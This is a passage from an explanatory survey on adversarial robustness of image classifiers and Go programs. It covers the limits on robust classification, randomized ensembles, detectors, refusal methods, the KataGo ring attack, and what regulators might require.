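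Robustness within a ball can also cause mistakes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that people read them as different digits. The changes stayed within an ℓ∞ budget to which a network was provably robust, so the network had to keep its original answer, which was now wrong. This is a success for the defender under the corrupted-instance definition but an error under the error-region definition. These budgets are not much larger than usual. At a budget of 0.4, an attacker can already turn the two closest digits of different classes in Yang and colleagues' measurements into the same image, so no classifier can be robust around both.

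### Retraining doesn't change the geometry

The geometric theorems cover every way of dividing up the input space, so they apply equally to a fixed network, a network retrained every night and a panel of experts. In the earlier example of the two hemispheres, with 3,072 dimensions, equally common classes and a budget of 0.1, any classifier misclassifies or is vulnerable on practically every input from at least one of the classes. Its robust error therefore can't be noticeably below 50%, which a classifier can already achieve by giving every input the same label.

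Picking a classifier at random for each input doesn't get around the limit either, at least with two classes. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any such randomized classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well under attack.

1. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "A" for input x. For every threshold t between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that answers "A" whenever p(x) is above t.
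2. Take an input from class B, and suppose the attacker can raise p to at most 0.7. The randomized classifier then gets it wrong 70% of the time. Of the fixed classifiers, the 70% with thresholds below 0.7 get it wrong.
3. The same reasoning applies to inputs from class A, where the attacker lowers p. The randomized classifier's error under attack is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' errors.
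4. At least one of the fixed classifiers has an error no higher than that average.

The attack in the proof of Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off theorem is the same for every classifier, so a defender who knows it can adapt. In the example with 900 weak features, the attack reverses them all, and the defender could read them the other way round. But if the attacker shifts the features by only half as much, they carry no information about the label, and no defender can be right more than 95% of the time, whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

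When a result applies only to particular networks, a defender has more scope to avoid it by changing the network, but retraining in the same way may not be enough. In the setting that Vardi and colleagues studied, a network retrained on the same data would still be vulnerable to the same perturbation.

### When moving first is a disadvantage

A fixed defender has a problem that the geometric theorems don't describe. Suppose a company has two classifiers. Only change 1 fools classifier A, and only change 2 fools classifier B. If the company commits to either classifier and the attacker knows which, the attacker always wins. If the company instead tosses a coin to pick the classifier after the attacker has chosen a change, the attacker wins half the time.

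*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) uses the term "oblivious adversary" for an attacker who knows the defender's method and the probabilities it uses, but not the random outcome. Choosing at random among several classifiers helps against such an attacker if they are equally good in the worst case and no single input defeats all of them.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs on a line. Half the inputs have the label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. The first three rows of the table come from the paper's example, and the last row is an addition.

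| Classifier | Error on unmodified inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answers +1 only to the left of −½ | 25% | 100% |
| Answers +1 only to the right of ½ | 25% | 100% |
| Coin toss between those two | 25% | 75% |
| Always answers −1 | 50% | 50% |

When a coin toss picks the classifier, the attacker has to move an input at 0 left or right before knowing which classifier will label it, so the move works half the time. The inputs labelled +1 are still misclassified, because the attacker moves them to 0, where both classifiers output −1.

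The coin toss beats either classifier in the pair, but the fixed classifier in the last row beats the coin toss. We can find it with the threshold argument. Thresholds below one half give a classifier that is wrong 100% of the time under attack, and the other thresholds give the one that always answers −1, which is wrong 50% of the time. The average of these two error rates is 75%, which is the coin toss's error rate.

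Meunier and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the order of moves doesn't matter if the defender can choose at random among its classifiers. The lowest error the defender can guarantee then equals the highest error an attacker could force by moving first. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that with two classes, the defender doesn't need randomness if it can divide the space in any way. So with two classes, moving first puts a real defender at a disadvantage only because it is limited to the classifiers its training methods can find.

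With three classes, moving first can put the defender at a disadvantage even without that restriction. Suppose three equally common images from different classes lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.55. The attacker can make any two of the images coincide, but would need a budget of 0.58 to make all three coincide. Wherever two images can coincide, a fixed classifier has to favour one of them. An image is safe only if the classifier favours it over both of the others, so at most one image in three is safe. A classifier that chooses between the two classes with equal probability wherever their images can coincide is right half the time. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study such problems and concluded that randomization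 can play a crucial role when there are more than two classes.

Whoever has to commit first is at a disadvantage, and sometimes that is the person making the perturbation. Bastounis and colleagues describe Fawkes, a tool that makes small changes to photographs before they go online, so that a face-recognition system trained on them will misidentify the people in them. Once the photographs are public, their owner can't alter the copies others have saved, but the system's developer can wait for a training method that ignores the changes. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made this argument in a 2021 paper, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*.

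### When attacks cost something

Randomness can also help a two-class defender if attacks carry a penalty. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who gains 1 for each error and loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each input altered. They prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack can be best responses to each other, so whenever the defender adapts to the current attack, a different attack becomes the best one. It follows that an attack designed to work on every classifier does less damage than one tailored to a known classifier.

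They then proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better. Suppose λ, the attacker's penalty for each attack, is 0.3. The defender uses the original classifier 80% of the time and a second classifier, the best response to the attack on the first, the other 20%. Attacks on the original then work only 80% of the time. Attacks that fool only the second work 20% of the time, which gains the attacker less than the 0.3 penalty, so the attacker doesn't make them. Pydi and Jog point out that this result depends on the penalty. Without it, their own theorem applies, and a fixed classifier can do as well as any mixture.

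### Random mixtures in practice

Pinot and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples against the first, and used the second for a random 20% of inputs. Accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 42% to 55%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 83% to 80%.

The gain came from a weak attack, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The usual attack follows the gradient of the average loss, which may point in a direction that fools neither network. Suppose one network's boundary is 0.8 away in one direction, the other's is 0.8 away at a right angle to it, and an attack can move the input by at most 1. Moving straight toward either boundary fools one network. The average gradient points halfway between the two directions, so the usual attack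 moves the input only 0.71 toward each boundary and fools neither network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack targets the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy.

| Networks and images | One adversarially trained network | Random mixture, usual attack | Random mixture, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
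| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (budget 4/255) | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the new attack, the mixture was less accurate than the single network in every comparison, including those with ℓ2 budgets. Across the different odds tested for choosing each network, the ResNet-20 mixture did best when it always used the first one, which makes it a fixed classifier again.

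Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks aimed at one of the others, so they seemed to resemble classifiers A and B. But a random choice among the three was only 14.9% accurate under the new attack, which must often have found a single change that fooled more than one network. Resisting attacks aimed at one another is therefore poor evidence that networks share no weakness.

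Meunier and colleagues trained the networks in their mixture against attacks on the mixture as a whole. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just over one percentage point. With two networks, training took about four times as long. Their tests predate Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a random mixture to be useful and introduced a new way to train one.

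A fixed defender can sometimes imitate a randomized one where randomness does help. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a classifier that draws many random settings in advance and reuses them for a majority vote on each input. Suppose a randomized classifier is right at least 60% of the time on every permitted version of an image. In a 32×32 colour image with 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 permits at most 17^3,072 versions. By a standard probability bound, a vote over about 435,000 settings is right on all of them with 99% probability. That is a lot of computation for one picture, and voting doesn't help with the coin toss between A and B, because the coin toss is right only half the time.

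### Finding one mistake and repeating it

A fixed classifier that doesn't use randomness gives the same answer to the same input every time, so an attacker who finds one mistake can keep reusing it. Suppose each independent try has a one in a million chance of finding a mistake. The attacker has a 63% chance of finding one within a million tries, and every later try can succeed by repeating it. Over ten million tries, the expected number of successes is about nine million, compared with ten if the defender's mistakes changed at random after every try.

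*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) applies this to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate. An attacker who submits unmodified test images finds a mistake after 50 tries on average. If the attacker then submits that same image for the rest of 10,000 tries, the overall error rate rises to about 99.5%. Adversarial training often makes the search easier, because it tends to raise the error rate on unmodified images.

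Goodfellow calculates that keeping the overall error rate at 5% over 10,000 tries would require an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. That calculation assumes every search takes the average number of tries. Some attackers find an error early and then have thousands of tries left, and including them brings the required rate closer to one in 100,000.

Randomness with fixed probabilities helps the defender only a little. A mistake may not repeat, so the attacker has to count each input's failures and choose the input that fails most often. Any input for which the correct label isn't the most likely answer will fail at least half the time.

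How serious this is depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. In Goodfellow's example of a guarded building with face recognition, an intruder who keeps coming back in different patterned glasses will probably be arrested. Someone trying to get a fake video past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts and then spread the one that passes. An attacker with a copy of the model can do the search in private, so the first attempt the defender sees is one that works.

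### A moving target

Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", even one that uses randomness, and that models will have to keep changing after deployment. His simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer repeats. This holds the attacker's success rate to the ordinary error rate, which no fixed classifier can do once the attacker has found a mistake. He offers it as an illustration rather than a practical defence. Two people may innocently submit the same email to a spam filter, which would refuse to classify the second copy. An attacker can avoid exact repeats by adding a little noise to each copy. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect thousands of different mistakes beforehand and use each one once.

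Retraining between attacks is the more practical version, but it works only if the new model makes different mistakes. Nakkiran's experiments showed that ordinary attacks often transfer to a newly trained network. If an input that fools Monday's model has a 50% chance of fooling Tuesday's, retraining overnight halves the attacker's success rate instead of returning it to one in a million. The attacker can improve the odds by training several models and keeping only the inputs that fool all of them.

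Goodfellow expects that a changing model would also need other protections, such as limits on how many queries each user can make. A model can change only so fast without losing accuracy, and query limits would slow an attacker's search so that the model changes before the search is finished.

### Refusing to answer

A classifier that may refuse doubtful inputs can offer a guarantee without limiting how much an attacker changes an input. *Beyond Perturbations*, a 2020 paper by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, describes a method that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. It first fits a classifier to the training examples. It then looks for another classifier from the same family that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs. The method refuses the inputs where the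 two disagree, because the training data don't determine their labels, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

Suppose the method has n training examples and n test inputs, and the true rule belongs to a family that can label at most d points in every possible way. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the method answers at most √(d/n) of the test inputs wrongly and refuses at most √(d/n) of the normal inputs. With d = 10,000 and n = 100 million, both bounds are about 1%. They hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the defender.

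The guarantee allows the method to refuse every altered input. That is workable for a spam filter, which can treat a refused message as spam, but a self-driving car that refuses to interpret a road sign still has to decide what to do. The method is also not a fixed defender in the sense used here, because it examines the attacker's inputs before choosing its answers. The guarantee uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems for the sphere and the cube.

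### Detecting attacks

Detection is fairly easy if the attacker has to move first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. An attacker who moves second can look for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector, and published detectors have repeatedly failed against such attacks.

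Robust detection of adversarial examples is nearly as hard as robust classification, as Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts a normal input x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x. It can then be turned into a classifier that needs no detector and is robust around x up to distance ε/2.

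1. Given a possibly altered input x′, search all points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and answer with that point's label.
2. If x′ is within ε/2 of x, the search will find something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it.
3. Any point it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted the point, its label is correct.

Searching every point takes far too long to be a usable defence, but the method does imply that the geometric limits also apply to detectors. For the two hemispheres in 3,072 dimensions, any classifier has at least one class in which at most 2.7% of inputs are robust to changes of 0.05. A detector can therefore protect at most 2.7% of that class against changes of 0.1.

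The theorem can also be used to check published results. Tramèr examined 13 detectors and found that the reported performance of 11 would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Given how many defences have been broken, it is much more likely that the tests used weak attacks than that the detectors had solved the harder problem of robust classification without anyone noticing.

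### Go programs

Superhuman programs for the board game Go provide a test with no perturbation ball, since the opponent can only play legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

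The attacking program's most effective strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones, so the attacker can win without playing Go well. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and strong human players learned to use it without a computer's help. The attackers could search for a weakness by playing as many practice games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could reuse the strategy they found because it kept working.

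The geometric theorems can't explain KataGo's blind spot. Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so at least one of the two players has a fixed strategy that never loses. A fixed player can therefore in principle be impossible to exploit, and the blind spot is a flaw that KataGo's training left behind.

KataGo still had that flaw after training against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 paper by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that contain the trap, several rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the defended programs still had enough of the old weakness for attackers to find it again.

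### What engineers and regulators should conclude

Researchers disagree about how much the inevitability theorems should matter in practice. Bastounis and colleagues argue that regulators who write general, unquantified rules about AI reliability have to acknowledge these results. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. They accept that a gap remains between the theorems and practical systems, but regard the theory as a plausible high-level explanation of why current classifiers are vulnerable.

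Mahloujifar and colleagues were more hopeful in 2019, arguing from their measurements of real image data that the theory should not end the search for robust classifiers. Later half-space estimates strengthened their case, although Zhang and Evans's objection about unrealistic errors applies to both sets of measurements.

The two positions are compatible. Mahloujifar and colleagues are right that nobody has shown robust classification of photographs to be impossible at the usual perturbation budgets, so a developer can't use the theorems to excuse a fragile product. Bastounis and colleagues are also right to object to a requirement without numbers. If "resilient" meant that no attack ever succeeds, a classifier with an error rate of one in a million would fail the requirement as soon as somebody found and used an input it gets wrong.

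A testable requirement would have to state what changes the attacker can make, how many tries the attacker gets and what share of them may succeed. Even then, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million random tests without an error, and the result covers only ordinary inputs. Passing a test under attack proves little if the attack was weak. Rules about how a company operates a model avoid some of this difficulty, because an inspector can check directly whether the company limits queries, notices repeated inputs and replaces the model soon after someone finds a way to fool it.
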